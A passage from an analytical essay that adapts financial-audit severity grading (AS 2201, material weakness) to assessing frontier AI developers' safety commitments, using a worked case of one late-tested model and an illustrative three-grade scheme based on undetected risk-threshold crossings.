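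The gap is bigger if the developer never promised to test before internal use. European Accreditation says in another answer that auditors must establish that the client failed to fulfil a requirement before they grade a finding. Without the promise, there might be no requirement and so nothing to grade. The financial model works better here because a missing control is a deficiency whenever the company needs that control to meet the control objective. If an outside body set the objective, the developer could not remove the deficiency by deleting the promise from its framework.

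The AI RMF does not grade failures by seriousness. MAP 5.1 covers the likelihood and size of a system's impacts, which resemble the auditor's two questions, but it concerns the system's risks, not lapses in the organisation's processes. If a practitioner decided that the example developer had missed the outcome in MEASURE 2.6, the framework would offer no guidance on whether that miss was trivial or decisive.

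Homewood and colleagues suggest that a reviewer checking a developer's compliance with its own framework could also grade each commitment, either as pass or fail or as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. These grades measure how fully the developer met each commitment. A developer could be "partially compliant" with both a reporting deadline and a testing rule, even though only the testing failure might let someone misuse a dangerous model.

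### What could replace the material misstatement

An auditor applying AS 2201 literally could not grade the late test, because an untested AI model does not put a wrong number in the accounts. The financial audit approach is useful here only if the criteria specify another harm for the controls to prevent.

A material misstatement can cause investors to lose money later, for example when they have paid too much for shares because the company overstated its profits. Auditors can look for the misstatement without having to predict those losses. Criteria for frontier developers need a similar event that a practitioner can find in a developer's records and that is closely connected to severe harm.

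A severe incident of the kind described in California's law is the most obvious candidate, and it is what the public most wants to prevent. But severe incidents are too rare to provide the kind of loss data that insurers have for car crashes. If 300 released models each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of causing a severe incident, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that none of them did (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a 1 in 10,000 chance with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 models without a severe incident. The record of older models would also be weak evidence about newer ones with greater abilities.

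Expert estimates would not establish how likely a severe incident is. If one specialist put the chance at 1 in 20 and another at 1 in 20,000, a practitioner could not tell from the developer's logs who was right. The phrase "reasonable possibility" would not help much either. Several commenters told the SEC that "reasonably possible" meant the same as "more than remote". On that reading, a deficiency that created a remote chance of killing thousands of people would never reach the most serious grade. That limit is sensible for accounting errors but hard to defend for weapons.

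A broken public commitment is much easier to establish, because the practitioner compares the promise with the records and does not have to estimate probabilities. However, this test would treat very different failures alike. If the example developer promised to publish a report within 30 days and took 31, it would have broken a commitment, just as it did with the untested model.

The best candidate is probably an undetected crossing of a risk threshold. In this case, a model has reached a threshold, the developer does not know this and has not applied the safeguards required at that level, and someone uses or obtains the model. This happens earlier than a severe incident, and identifying it does not require predicting whether an attacker would succeed. It also distinguishes an untested model from a late report.

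Grading deficiencies by thresholds depends on the outside list of thresholds and the minimum test requirements that the criteria would need anyway, and it cannot correct mistakes in them. If a threshold is too high, a dangerous model might never reach it. If the tests are weak, the developer and the practitioner might both miss that a model has crossed a threshold.

The other two candidates would still be useful. People who write the thresholds could work backwards from the severe incidents they want to prevent. Practitioners could treat some broken commitments as warning signs, as auditors do with the indicators of material weakness in AS 2201. Those indicators include fraud of any size by senior managers and a material error that the auditor found but the company's controls would have missed. For a developer, the equivalents could be an executive hiding a test result, or untested use that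 the practitioner discovered before the company did.

### An illustration with three grades

The following illustrative scheme, which does not come from any published standard, treats the undetected crossing as the harm. In the table, "unprotected use" means that someone uses or obtains a model above a threshold without the safeguards required at that level.

| Grade | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
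| Deficiency | A control is missing, badly designed or not working, but at least two other working safeguards prevent unprotected use | The practitioner tells managers in writing |
| Serious deficiency | Only one other working safeguard prevents unprotected use | The practitioner also tells the board in writing |
| Critical weakness | There is a reasonable possibility of unprotected use | The practitioner gives an adverse opinion and describes the weakness in the public report |

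Nobody knows whether an unmeasured model is above a threshold, so the practitioner would presume that it is unless the developer had evidence to the contrary before the model's first use. Such evidence might show that the model was a lightly retrained version of one that had tested far below every threshold. This way, the practitioner would check what the developer knew and when, instead of arguing about probability. The presumption would sometimes be harsh on the developer of a harmless model, but the developer could avoid that by testing on time.

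The criteria could also attach a consequence to the top grade. Homewood and colleagues discuss delaying actions such as training or deploying a model until the company complies in "key areas" it defined before the review. In their version, the company could select the findings it agrees with. A developer that wanted to launch a model would have a reason to disagree with any finding that would delay the launch, so the practitioner should assign the grade.

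### Grading one late test in ten

The example developer's failure rate of 10 per cent is a poor measure of severity, because it treats every model as equally dangerous. It is also a poor predictor of how reliable the rule will be in future. If a practitioner treated the ten models as a sample of the process's performance, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 0.3 to 45 per cent.

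The rate does not settle the question either way. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective even if it does not work every time, but auditors must consider what a deviation reveals about the control. Deloitte's *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* reports that SEC staff reminded companies and auditors in 2015 to identify and describe a deficiency properly before assessing its severity. The deficiency here is the access system, which let staff open any of the ten models before it was tested, and the late test is the visible result.

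The grade then depends on what an untested model could do, who could use it and whether another safeguard was in place. Suppose the model tested late was the most capable the developer had built, so results from earlier models could not show that it was below the thresholds. All 400 employees could use it, and it could run code on the company's network. The developer applied its filters and account monitoring only to customers, so no other safeguard limited what an employee, or a thief with an employee's password, could do with the model. This is a critical weakness, and the developer would get an adverse opinion despite testing nine models on time. The reassuring test result three weeks later would not change the grade, just as a company can have a material weakness in its financial controls even when its accounts are accurate.

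The grade would fall to a serious deficiency if every new model had run behind the safeguards required at the highest threshold until its tests were complete, and independent specialists had tried and failed to break those safeguards. The failure rate would still be 10 per cent, but one working safeguard would have remained. Under the same conditions, a developer that tested five of its ten models late could receive the same grade, although its failure rate would be 50 per cent.

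Other changes to the original facts would make less difference than they might seem to.

| Single change to the original facts | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The late model was a lightly retrained version of a safe one | Critical weakness | The same gap would have let staff open the most capable model before its test |
| Staff compared access logs with test records every month | Critical weakness | The check could find untested use only after it had happened |
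| The late test showed that the model had crossed a threshold | Critical weakness | The result would confirm the danger, but the gap already existed |

The monthly check in this table would matter more in finance, where finding an error before publication may make up for a control that failed to prevent it. A developer cannot recover stolen model weights, so checks after a theft should rarely lower the deficiency's severity grade, although they are still valuable for finding weaknesses.

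Deficiencies could also combine. Suppose the developer had the strict safeguards from the milder version, but had changed them in June and never retested them. The practitioner could no longer count them as working. The untested safeguards and the gap in the access system would together amount to a critical weakness again, even if the developer had recorded the two problems in different departments.

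### The risk of false precision

Critics could object that grades make a practitioner's uncertain judgements about the model and its safeguards look like measurements. A reader who sees "serious deficiency" may assume that somebody calculated the danger. This objection has some force because agreement between assessors who have rated security controls has been uneven. Companies would also have a strong incentive to argue a critical weakness down by one grade.

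Without grades, a practitioner who gives an overall opinion would still have to decide whether a failure is serious enough to change it. Readers would see the decision without knowing the rule behind it. Financial auditors also work without exact probabilities, and part of their test is whether a deficiency would trouble "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs".

The three grades in the illustration are ranks and do not measure risk. A critical weakness is not three times as dangerous as a deficiency, so adding up a company's grades to produce a score would be a mistake. Practitioners could limit the false precision by publishing their reasons for each critical weakness, including which safeguards they counted and why. Worked examples would also help, like the significant deficiencies and material weaknesses that the PCAOB included in an appendix to Auditing Standard No. 2,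 the predecessor of AS 2201.

This reply is weakest at the boundary between a serious deficiency and a critical weakness, and that boundary determines the opinion. Two practitioners could still disagree about whether a safeguard was "working" if specialists had spent only two days trying to break it. The criteria would have to specify the minimum effort specialists must spend on trying, which is a technical question that can't be settled by a grading scheme.
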